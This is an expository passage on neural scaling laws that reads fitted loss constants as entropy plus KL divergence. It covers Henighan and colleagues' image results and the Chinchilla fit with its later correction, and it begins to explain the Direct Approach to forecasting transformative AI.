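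The constant here is therefore entirely divergence. This does not contradict their interpretation, which assumes that training and test data come from the same source, but it shows that a curve with a constant term can fit well even when the constant is not the entropy. They also note that a regularization method in the mathematics experiments may have distorted the compute curve.

A similar case arose with images. They tested models that had learned from YFCC100M on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and again found a power law plus a constant. A model that matches YFCC100M perfectly still gives the wrong probabilities for ImageNet, so in the limit its loss would be

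H(ImageNet) + KL(ImageNet‖YFCC100M)

The fitted constant estimates this sum. Henighan and colleagues could not separate the two terms because they had no independent estimate of ImageNet's entropy. They could not get one by training on ImageNet, since their models overfitted.

### Language and captions, where no constant appeared

Henighan and colleagues had data from much larger models for language than for anything else, but the language losses still followed a power law without a visible bend. They wrote that they could not yet meaningfully estimate the entropy of natural language. The largest models had also not trained to convergence, so a deviation from the trend would have been hard to interpret. The text part of the captioned images had no measurable constant term either.

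The researchers could still measure the mutual information between a picture and its caption, which is the average number of nats by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. To estimate it, they subtracted a model's loss on pictures with captions from its loss on the same kind of pictures with blank captions. Models that had never seen blank captions handled them badly, which roughly doubled the estimate, so the researchers first trained the models further on an even mixture of data with and without captions.

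Billion-parameter models obtained about 8 nats of information about a picture from an average caption. The best captioning models had a loss of about 3.4 nats per word, so for them the 8 nats about a 32×32 picture amounted to two or three words. This calculation needs no extrapolated constant, but it still includes divergence, because the difference between two losses contains the difference between two divergences. The estimate also kept growing with the logarithm of the model size. At that rate, a model would need about 3 trillion parameters to use 20% of the information in a caption, twice the share that a billion-parameter model uses.

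### How large a model must be

If the reducible loss is the KL divergence, the fits predict how large a model must be to come within any chosen distance of a perfect one. For 8×8 images and a billion parameters, the reducible loss is

192 × (10⁹ / 80)^−0.24 = 192 × 0.0198 = 3.8 nats per image

The fitted entropy is 192 × 3.12, or 599 nats per image, so less than 1% of the model's loss can still be reduced. Henighan and colleagues concluded that billion-parameter transformers are nearly perfect models of these tiny images.

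The same calculation for larger pictures gives very different results.

| Image size | Fitted entropy (nats per image) | Reducible loss at 10⁶ parameters | Reducible loss at 10⁹ parameters | Parameters for 4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 599 | 20 | 3.8 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 16×16 | 2,028 | 127 | 28 | 7 × 10¹² |
| 32×32 | 6,758 | 874 | 356 | 10²⁴ |

A billion-parameter model of 32×32 images still has a KL divergence of 356 nats. Reaching 4 nats means reducing that by a factor of 89. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes only 26% of the remaining divergence, so this would take 15 such increases, to about 10²⁴ parameters. The exponent in the table is rounded to 0.13. If the true value were 0.125 or 0.135 and the curve still passed through 356 nats at a billion parameters, the model would need 4 × 10²⁴ or 3 × 10²³ parameters, respectively.

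The compute forecasts are similarly extreme. By these fits, reaching 1 nat per image would take 1.7 × 10¹⁰ petaflop/s-days for 16×16 images and 2.7 × 10²⁶ for 32×32 images, compared with about 6,700 for training Chinchilla. For 8×8 images, Henighan and colleagues list 1.9 × 10³ petaflop/s-days, but the constants of their per-token fit give 1.9 × 10⁴. Their other per-image figures agree with the per-token fits, so the listed exponent is probably a misprint. They expected the compute needed for a near-perfect model to grow as a steep power law of the image resolution, or even exponentially, but noted that practical tasks do not need a perfect model.

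They also made a forecast for a video model that predicts the last of 16 frames from the other 15, which leaves much less uncertainty than an isolated picture. They estimated that it would take about 10¹³ parameters and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days to come within a few nats per frame of the entropy. The two numbers come from separate curves and do not describe a single sensible training run. By C ≈ 6ND, a model of that size could process only about 14 billion tokens with that much compute. Their formula for the best size of a video model gives about 2 × 10¹¹ parameters for the same budget, a fiftieth as many. But according to the model-size curve, a model that small would not get close enough even at convergence, so at least one of the curves must be wrong by the time it reaches the target.

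### Errors in the constants

Henighan and colleagues could check some of the constants against each other, because the loss also falls with the amount of training data, and the limit of that curve should be the same entropy. For 8×8 images, the constant was 599 nats per image from the data curve and 602 from the compute curve. For 16×16 images, the figures were 2,013 and 2,023. They considered the pairs quite similar, which is true of them as estimates of entropy, since the values in each pair differ by only half a percent.

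The forecasts, however, concern divergences of a few nats. The model-size formula puts the total loss of a billion-parameter model at 602.8 nats for 8×8 images. Subtracting 599 leaves a divergence of 3.8 nats, but subtracting 602 leaves 0.8. The model is close to the fitted limit in both cases, but the two estimates of its divergence differ by a factor of almost five. For 16×16 images, the constants differ by 10 nats, which is more than a third of the 28 nats of divergence that the formula gives for a billion-parameter model.

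For 32×32 images, the model-size fit gives a constant of 2.20 nats per token. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 2.195 to 2.205, which over 3,072 tokens can shift the total by up to 15 nats in either direction. The compute fit puts the irreducible loss at 6,806 nats per image, about 48 more than the model-size fit, which would leave a billion-parameter model about 308 nats to learn instead of 356. The claim that such a model still has hundreds of nats to learn is fairly safe as long as the constant is roughly right. The forecast of 10²⁴ parameters is less so, because it is for a loss only 4 nats above the entropy, and the fits do not determine the entropy to within 40 nats.

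The choice of formula is a further source of error. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula that smoothly joins several power laws to the video measurements from Henighan and colleagues' plot. The fitted formula accurately predicted held-out points at larger compute. More than one formula can therefore extrapolate accurately over a limited range, and their limits can differ.

### The contradiction between compute and data

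Adding a constant did not remove the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found between their compute and data formulas. Henighan and colleagues studied it with 8×8 and 16×16 images. For 16×16 images, the best model size was about 2.8 × 10⁸ × C^0.74 parameters. Dividing the compute by six times this size gives the number of tokens, and solving for C gives

C ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴² × D^3.9

This converts the data curve into a curve against compute. As with text, the reducible loss falls faster along the compute curve than along the data curve, so the two curves eventually cross. A 5% change in the exponent of the best model size moves the crossing a long way.

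Henighan and colleagues offered a possible explanation, which they had not tested. Small models need several passes over the data to learn what they can from it, while larger models learn more in a single pass. As models grow, their learning curves approach the data curve from above. If the two eventually merge, further passes bring no benefit, and the compute curve has to bend to follow the data curve. The best split between model size and data would then change.

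The contradiction also depends on the interpretation of the constants. To compare the reducible losses, Henighan and colleagues subtracted a different constant from each curve. Taken literally, the fits for 16×16 images level off at 2,023 nats for compute and 2,013 for data, so at very large scale the compute curve stays above the data curve, as it should. The contradiction returns if both curves must end at the same entropy, as their interpretation requires.

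### Classification near the irreducible loss

Henighan and colleagues tested whether larger models have much more to offer once the loss curve levels off. They took their models of 32×32 pictures and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a new classifier, which received the last internal activations averaged over all pixels. They then trained the whole network to name the object in ImageNet pictures. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design for classification from scratch.

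Pretraining on pixel prediction barely helped small models but greatly helped large ones. The pretrained models' classification loss and error rate both fell as pure power laws of model size, even beyond 10⁷ parameters, where the pixel-prediction loss appeared close to its limit. Networks without pretraining overfitted as they grew. Henighan and colleagues concluded that a great deal of meaningful information may lie in the "last few bits" before the irreducible loss. They also offered another explanation, that pretraining protects large models from overfitting.

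The phrase "last few bits" is misleading for these models. According to the fitted curve, a model with 10⁷ parameters still has a reducible loss of 0.21 nats per token, or about 650 nats per picture. The curve looks nearly flat because this is only 9% of the total loss. The models' classification still improved, which shows that a model can keep learning useful things while its loss curve looks nearly flat. The experiment does not test what happens within a few nats of the entropy.

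Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text generated by programs with known probabilities and text sampled from an existing language model. Because they knew p, they could calculate the entropy and measure the divergence directly. They trained networks to fill in a hidden word until the loss was almost equal to the entropy, then used the networks' internal activations for classification. Larger models were more accurate by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on the three datasets, though all the models had almost the same loss.

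Lower divergence does not always make a model more useful for other tasks. On a task about the grammar of the generated sentences, a classifier given the exact true probabilities was right 39.7% of the time, while one given the activations of a 235-million-parameter transformer was right 49.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to find solutions that are insensitive to small changes in the parameters, that large networks contain more insensitive solutions, and that these transfer better to new tasks. A similar effect, rather than extra information about the pictures, could explain part of the ImageNet result.

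Improvement on other tasks also has limits. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 4,800 experiments with image classifiers of up to 10 billion parameters. As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on other image tasks levelled off and in some cases fell. These models learned from labelled images rather than by predicting pixels, so the result does not directly contradict Henighan and colleagues, but it shows that a smooth trend on one task need not extend to others.

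Researchers can check a forecast of accuracy by training the model, but they can't check a forecast of the divergence this way because measuring it requires the true distribution. Yan and colleagues used next-pixel models of 32×32 images to predict ImageNet accuracy at five times the largest compute budget in their fit. They predicted 46.39%, and the model they then trained scored 46.41%. They also forecast 79% at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would require about 40 billion parameters and, as they acknowledge, is thousands of times beyond the range they tested.

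### Uses on other kinds of data

A study in particle physics closely parallels the original experiments. A jet is a spray of particles from a collision, and a tokenizer can turn it into a sequence of tokens, one per particle. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on about 180 million recorded jets. The loss fell as a power law of model size towards 7.193 nats per token, which they interpret as the entropy. Assigning equal probability to each of the 32,768 tokens in their vocabulary would give a loss of 10.397 nats. They call the 3.204-nat gap between these two values the learnable window. Their smallest model, with 25,000 parameters, closed 98.4% of it.

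Amram and colleagues compare this with a gap of 8.684 nats for Chinchilla, whose vocabulary is almost the same size, and suggest that jets are mostly random. The comparison assumes that both constants are entropies. As a check, they also fitted the loss against the amount of data. The unconstrained fit put the constant above a loss that one of the models had reached, which is impossible for an entropy, so they set it to the lowest measured loss, 7.195 nats. Its agreement with the first figure therefore mainly shows that the curve is already flat.

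They list the particles of a jet in order of momentum and suspect that another order might be easier to learn. By the chain rule, a fixed rule for ordering the particles has almost no effect on the total information in a jet. A substantially lower constant under a different order would therefore mean that the current one includes divergence as well as entropy.

If the constant is the entropy, different models of the same data must share it. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) applies this rule when comparing models that process images with a separate encoder to models without one, fitting a single constant to both for each kind of loss. Separate constants could each absorb part of the difference between the designs without reliably estimating the entropy. The loss of the encoder-based models fell about twice as steeply on multimodal data as on text, even when the constant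 was set to 5% of its fitted value. The exponents, and any predicted point at which one design overtakes the other, were more sensitive to the constant.

Other researchers have applied the interpretation to losses that are not cross-entropies. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) equates the limit of the loss with the entropy of the training data. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data, usually by minimizing a squared error. A squared error can be read as entropy plus divergence only with further assumptions that turn it into a log probability.

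Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion*, measured a loss that adds the length of a compressed picture to a penalty for errors in the reconstruction. Only the length is a cross-entropy. The network that turns the picture into codes also changes during training, so the codes have no fixed entropy shared by all the models. They present the constant term in the scaling law as the entropy, but fit a pure power law, with no such term, to the total loss of five models. The fitted exponent is only 0.0147, which means that halving the loss would take about 10²⁰ times as many parameters. A large constant left in the loss would produce an exponent this small.

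For gene expression, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, spells out the assumptions needed for a conversion. He used measurements of how active 512 genes were in each of 200,000 human cells. His models saw 85% of the values and predicted the rest, and their squared error fell with model size towards a fitted limit of 1.444. If the remaining errors follow a bell curve with the same variance σ² for every gene, the entropy is

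½ log₂(2πe σ²) = ½ log₂(17.08 × 1.444) = 2.31 bits per hidden value

The variance of the errors differs between genes. In one of the largest models, the squared error of a gene at the 90th percentile was ten times that of a gene at the 10th. A bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, and averaging unequal variances before taking the logarithm raises the result further. So 2.31 bits is an upper bound even if the limit of 1.444 is right. The limit is also uncertain, because the largest model, with 101 million parameters, did slightly worse than one with 19 million. Kendiukhov also found that the amount of data had almost no effect, but every run had the same number of training steps, so models with more data trained on each cell less often.

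He calls the estimate preliminary and specific to how he processed the measurements. The formula gives the entropy of a continuous quantity, which, unlike the entropy of a sequence of tokens, depends on the units. Doubling every expression value would add exactly one bit to the result without changing anything about the cells.

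## A constant term for language models: the Chinchilla fit and its correction, 2022 to 2024

In 2020, Henighan and colleagues could fit a constant to the loss curves for images, video and mathematics but not to those for language. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one for language in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimating the irreducible loss of text at 1.69 nats per token. Two years later, another group recovered part of the data from one of the paper's figures and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constant is 1.82. The change is small compared with a total loss of about 2 nats, but it removes almost a third of the estimated divergence of Chinchilla, the model the 2022 paper introduced.

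### Three ways to split a compute budget

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training data. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. No run went through the whole collection even once, so the training loss was a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. They then estimated the best split in three ways:

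- Training-curve envelope: They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded which size had reached the lowest loss.
- IsoFLOP profiles: They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes with each, giving the smaller models more tokens. The final losses for one budget form a valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size. A parabola fitted to the valley gives the best size.
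- Parametric fit: They fitted a single formula for the loss, with N and D as its variables, to the final losses of all these runs, and calculated the best split from the formula.

The best model size grew as C^0.50 according to the envelope, C^0.49 according to the isoFLOP profiles and C^0.46 according to the parametric fit. Kaplan and colleagues had found C^0.73. With their exponent, ten times as much compute calls for a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.5, both grow by a factor of 3.2.

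Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result at the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Their estimates of the best size for this budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on all 19 parts of the Pile that they tested, for example 0.667 bits per byte against 0.691 on web pages. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget. It is much weaker evidence for the exact exponent, because it is a single comparison and they had no other runs at that scale.

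### Entropy, size and data in one formula

The parametric fit uses the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues derive it by comparing three predictors of the next token. The first, f\*, is the best predictor possible. The next, f_N, is the best transformer with N parameters. The last, f_ND, is the transformer that one actually gets by training on D tokens, seeing each token once. Adding and subtracting the losses of the first two gives

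L(f_ND) = L(f\*) + [L(f_N) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_ND) − L(f_N)]

The loss of f\* is the lowest possible cross-entropy, so it is the entropy of the text. The two brackets therefore add up to the KL divergence. The bracket with f_N and f\* is the part of the divergence due to limited size, since there may be no transformer with N parameters that matches the true probabilities. The other bracket is the part due to limited data and training. In the formula, E stands for the entropy, A/N^α for the effect of size and B/D^β for the effect of data and training.

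This entropy can be above the entropy rate because the model's context is limited. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* gives the extreme case of the first token in a sequence, where no model can do better than the overall frequencies of tokens.

The decomposition into three parts is exact, but the formula also assumes that both brackets are power laws and that the effect of limited data does not depend on model size, although f_ND and f_N both depend on it. Hoffmann and colleagues justify the second assumption with results from optimization theory, in which the rate of convergence does not depend on the number of parameters. Theory for simpler cases suggested exponents of about 1/2 for both terms, but the fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28.

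Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that the formula lacks theoretical support and often fits much worse than other methods. They prefer to fix either N or D and fit a separate power law plus a constant for the other. *Skaling* (2026) keeps the two power-law terms but raises their sum to another fitted exponent, so the effect of adding data depends on model size.

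One clear advantage of the formula over the separate curves of 2020 is that its compute and data trends cannot contradict each other. The lowest loss with D tokens is E + B/D^β, and the loss of a model of finite size N always exceeds this by A/N^α.

### How the fit works

Fitting the formula means choosing the five numbers E, A, B, α and β that best match the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithm of each predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured loss, so that an error of 1% counts the same at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 4. They wrote the predicted logarithm as

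ln L = ln [exp(ln E) + exp(ln A − α ln N) + exp(ln B − β ln D)]

This is called the log-sum-exp form. The program fits ln E, ln A and ln B, whose exponentials are always positive, so the entropy estimate E cannot be negative. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that logarithms also make it easier to handle terms that differ by many orders of magnitude.

For each run, let z be the difference between the two logarithms. The penalty for the run is the Huber loss:

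- z²/2 if |z| is at most δ
- δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| is larger

The penalty grows with the square of the error for small errors and roughly in proportion to it for large ones, so a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. With δ = 0.001, the switch happens at an error of about 0.1%, or 0.002 nats at a loss of 2. A 1% error then counts 19 times as much as a 0.1% error, compared with 100 times under a squared penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger values of δ made the formula follow the small runs too closely and predict the large ones poorly.

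To minimize the total penalty they used L-BFGS, an algorithm that starts from a guess and moves downhill, using the slope and an estimate of the curvature. It stops when it no longer makes noticeable progress. Because it can end in a local minimum, they started it from every point of a grid, with five values each for α, β and ln E and six each for ln A and ln B. That makes 4,500 starting points. The best result was

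L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best fit is hard to find, even though there are few unknowns. Near it, changing the exponents α or β affects the error strongly, while changing A or B barely affects it. In an artificial example without noise, Czech and colleagues found that the curvature in the steepest direction was 3.5 × 10¹¹ times that in the flattest. An algorithm can therefore find the exponents but stop before it has found A and B, because the error is barely falling.

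They avoid the problem by searching only over the exponents α and β. Once these are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives the best values of those three directly. In the same example, this reduces the ratio of curvatures to about 11.

### The compute-optimal split

The formula also gives the best split between size and data for any compute budget. Since C ≈ 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes

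L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger model reduces the size term but leaves less compute for data. At the best size, the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term and the data term are therefore always in the ratio β to α at the optimum. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where

a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β), G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. If β is smaller than α, as in the published fit, the data term of the loss shrinks more slowly with added tokens than the model-size term does with added parameters, so the number of tokens has to grow faster than the number of parameters.

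Substituting these values into the formula makes both terms proportional to the same power of C:

L = E + K C^−γ

with

γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = 6^γ (A G^−α + B G^β)

This is the power law plus constant that Henighan and colleagues had fitted to compute. Here it follows from the joint formula and has the same constant E. The exponent γ is smaller than both α and β because each increase in compute is split between a larger model and more data. With the published constants before rounding, γ is 0.155. Ten times as much compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 88 times as much compute.

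For a fixed compute budget, the fitted loss changes very little with model size near its minimum. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the published constants give a best size of about 41 billion parameters, and they predict a loss only 0.003 nats higher at Chinchilla's actual size of 70 billion. Small errors in measured losses can therefore change the estimated best size substantially.

The isoFLOP method also has an error, though a smaller one. When α and β differ, the loss curve at a fixed compute budget is asymmetric, so the minimum of a symmetric parabola fitted to it is slightly off. Czech and colleagues simulated the method with the rounded Chinchilla constants and model sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the optimum, and found that it underestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 5%. The percentage was the same at every budget, so the exponent was still correct.

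### Why the exponent fell from 0.73 to 0.50

Hoffmann and colleagues thought that Kaplan and colleagues had overestimated the exponent because they trained every model with the same learning-rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the parameters, and researchers usually lower it gradually during a run. Partway through a run, it had not yet been fully lowered, so the loss was higher than a shorter schedule would have given, and short training looked less effective than it is. Yan and colleagues later argued that losses from partway through a run are also too high for image models.

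Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters in over 900 runs, first imitating Kaplan and colleagues' setup and then correcting it step by step. The results below are for RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

| Setup | Exponent of the best model size |
|---|---|
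| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The imitation starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' original exponent was 0.88, before they adjusted it for batch size. The output layer turns a model's internal activations into scores for the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count makes little difference for a large model but misses most of the compute of a very small one. Kaplan and colleagues' warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, was so long that small models needed extra tokens to get past it.

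Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, changed the exponent by only 0.03. The last setup had no decay and still reached an exponent of 0.50. Porian and colleagues conclude that matching the decay to each run lowers the loss but is not needed to find the right exponent.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula without the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had not counted. They then simulated training runs over Kaplan and colleagues' range of model sizes. With the published constants, the best model size in these simulations grew as C^0.74. In a small experiment with models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

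For large models, both ways of counting give the same exponent. The value of 0.73 was reasonably accurate for small models but wrong for the much larger ones to which others applied it.

Leaving out the constant also distorted a second exponent, the one relating loss to compute. Before adjusting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law to this relationship and got an exponent of 0.057. In the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss falls with compute with an exponent of at least 0.155. When Pearce and Song fitted a pure power law to their simulated small models, they got 0.066 to 0.069. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving out the constant can shrink an exponent to less than half its correct value.

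### A correction from a coloured figure

The parametric fit did not match Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the best training length is 1.5 trillion tokens according to the envelope, 1.7 trillion according to the isoFLOP profiles, and 4.1 trillion according to the parametric fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the best model size grows slightly more slowly at large budgets than a power law would predict. They suggested that the parametric fit followed the large runs because the Huber loss treated the small ones as outliers.

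*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, found a different cause. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published the losses of their runs, but one of their figures showed each run as a dot whose position gave the model size and compute and whose colour gave the loss. The figure was a vector graphic, which stores the coordinates and colour of every dot, so Besiroglu and colleagues could read them from the file.

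The axis for model size had no tick marks, and the colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that had very little data for their model size and losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. They then fitted the same formula to the other 240 in the same way.

| | Published value, unrounded | New fit | Standard error of the new fit |
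|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent of the best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | |

With the new constants, the parametric fit agrees with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself, which was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the new constants give an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. The original constants give 59 tokens per parameter at that budget, and that ratio rises slowly with compute.

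Part of the disagreement came from rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file has the value 0.2849. The difference seems negligible, but β is the exponent of a very large number. For a run of 10¹¹ tokens, rounding multiplies the data term by

(10¹¹)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13

Rounding the values in the formula adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss, while the readings are precise to about 0.01 nats. When Besiroglu and colleagues used the unrounded values, most of the visible mismatch between the formula and the recovered data disappeared, and the log-likelihood, a measure of fit for which higher is better, rose from 562 to 838. Their own fit reached 880, still a clear improvement.

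The rest came from the fitting program. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses of the runs instead of adding them. The same parameter values minimize both, since an average is the sum divided by the number of runs. But L-BFGS stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold. Dividing by more than 400 made every improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this explanation.

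### Why the published intervals were too narrow

The same mistake explains why Hoffmann and colleagues' interval for the exponent of the best model size was so narrow in the parametric fit, at 0.454 to 0.455. Their intervals for the other two methods were 14 to 72 times as wide. They estimated all of them by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on many random selections of the data and recording how much the answer varies. If the program stops early every time, its answers stay close to where it started, so they vary little even though the data differ.

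Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit on 4,000 random selections, running each fit to convergence. The standard error of the exponent was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 240 × 50² = 600,000 training runs.

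Sun and Xiao (2026) checked this result in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*. They used a program to read 115 runs from a plot that shows loss as the height of each dot, which is more precise than reading losses from colours. They found an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide, close to Besiroglu and colleagues' result. The wide interval therefore does not come from errors in reading the figure.

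They could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every repeated fit from the original fit's final answer. The repeated fits then fail to move far enough, as they did with the slightly different mistake that the original authors described.

### What the correction does to the divergence

The correction raised both β and E. The two changes are connected because a data term that falls slowly towards a low constant can look much like one that falls quickly towards a higher constant. The table below gives the lowest loss a model of unlimited size could reach with different amounts of data, according to both sets of constants.

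| Training tokens | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 |
| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The experiments covered 5 to 500 billion tokens. At 10 billion tokens, the two fits differ by less than 0.001 nats, and at 100 billion by 0.02 nats. The difference grows to 0.12 nats only in the limit, where no one can measure it.

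For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10¹⁰ and D = 1.4 × 10¹², the published constants before rounding give

L = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921

and the corrected constants give

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

The total losses differ by less than 3%. The reducible loss, the estimate of the KL divergence, is 0.227 nats per token with the published constants and 0.157 with the corrected ones. Nearly all of the change is in the data term, which falls by almost half. Limited data accounts for most of Chinchilla's estimated divergence under the published constants, but only about as much as limited model size under the corrected ones.

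The same calculation for Gopher gives totals of 1.967 and 2.000 nats, so both fits correctly rank Chinchilla ahead, by 0.046 and 0.026 nats. Gopher's size term is about 0.05 nats in both fits, much smaller than its data term of 0.22 or 0.13 nats. The constant E does not directly affect a comparison between two models, because it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, but it is needed to estimate how far a single model is from perfect.

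Even the corrected estimate is imprecise. The standard error of E is 0.03 nats, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. If the total of 1.974 is right and E is off by up to two standard errors, the divergence could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.22 nats. The estimate also depends on which runs are included. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, E rose to 1.89 and β to 0.45, which puts Chinchilla's divergence at about 0.12 nats. Those five runs, out of 245, change the estimate by a fifth, although all of them were far from the conditions in which Chinchilla was trained.

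### Later checks of the constants

The sizes of the models in the original study are also slightly uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from their published layer dimensions. The results of a standard formula differed from the published count for every model, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified formula, which counts five attention matrices per layer instead of four, matched the published counts for 44 of the 50 models.

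They repeated the fit with the published sizes and with the sizes from both formulas. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

They then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see what would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor c has almost no effect on E or the exponents, because multiplying A by c^α compensates for it. The best number of tokens per parameter changes, but it still does not depend on the compute budget. Random errors mainly make the constants less certain. If the errors grow or shrink systematically with model size, α changes, and the best ratio rises or falls with compute.

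E changed most when Schaeffer and colleagues added the same number of parameters to every model, or subtracted it, trying values up to about 40 million in each direction. E rose from 1.565 at one extreme to 1.897 at the other, and α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. The 0.33-nat difference in E is twice Chinchilla's whole reducible loss under the corrected fit, though they call the change gentle because it is only 21%. The test was severe, since the largest subtraction removed nearly all of the smallest model's 42 million parameters. Their results support the rule of 20 tokens per parameter more strongly than any particular value of the divergence.

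The estimate of E also depends on the penalty used in the fit. Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the recovered runs, each using less than 10²¹ FLOP. A squared penalty on the losses gave E = 1.905, the same penalty on their logarithms gave 1.893, and a Huber penalty gave 1.827. For Chinchilla, the fit with a squared penalty on the losses implies a total loss of 2.02 nats and a divergence of 0.12, while the Huber fit implies 1.98 and 0.15.

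The squared penalty is the natural choice if the noise in the losses is normally distributed, and the Huber penalty if some runs are unreliable. It is unclear from the recovered data which is better. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that, even with a single penalty, formulas that fit these runs about equally well can give very different forecasts for larger models.

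## From a target divergence to a date for transformative AI, 2023

According to the corrected fit, Chinchilla's KL divergence is about 0.16 nats per token. That figure alone does not show how close the model is to human writing. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed converting the divergence into the length of model output that an expert must read to be confident that no human wrote it. They argued that if this length exceeds that of a scientific paper, the model is probably about as competent as the people who write such papers. A scaling law then gives the compute that such a model would need.

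Barnett and Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which calls their method the Direct Approach. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast had estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with biology, and its range spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a method that experiments could test.

### How much text a judge needs

Suppose a judge knows both the distribution p of human text and the distribution q of the model, and reads a text of unknown origin one token at a time. The judge starts with even odds. By Bayes' rule, each token x multiplies the odds of a human author by p(x)/q(x), with both probabilities conditional on the preceding text. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows by ln [p(x)/q(x)]. If a human did write the text, the average growth per token is

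Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] = KL(p‖q)

After k tokens, the expected log odds are k times the divergence. Odds of 10 to 1 have a logarithm of 2.3, so the judge needs about

k ≈ 2.3 / KL

tokens. At 0.16 nats per token, this is about 15 tokens. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, the length of a long paper, the divergence must be about 0.00023 nats per token, almost 700 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

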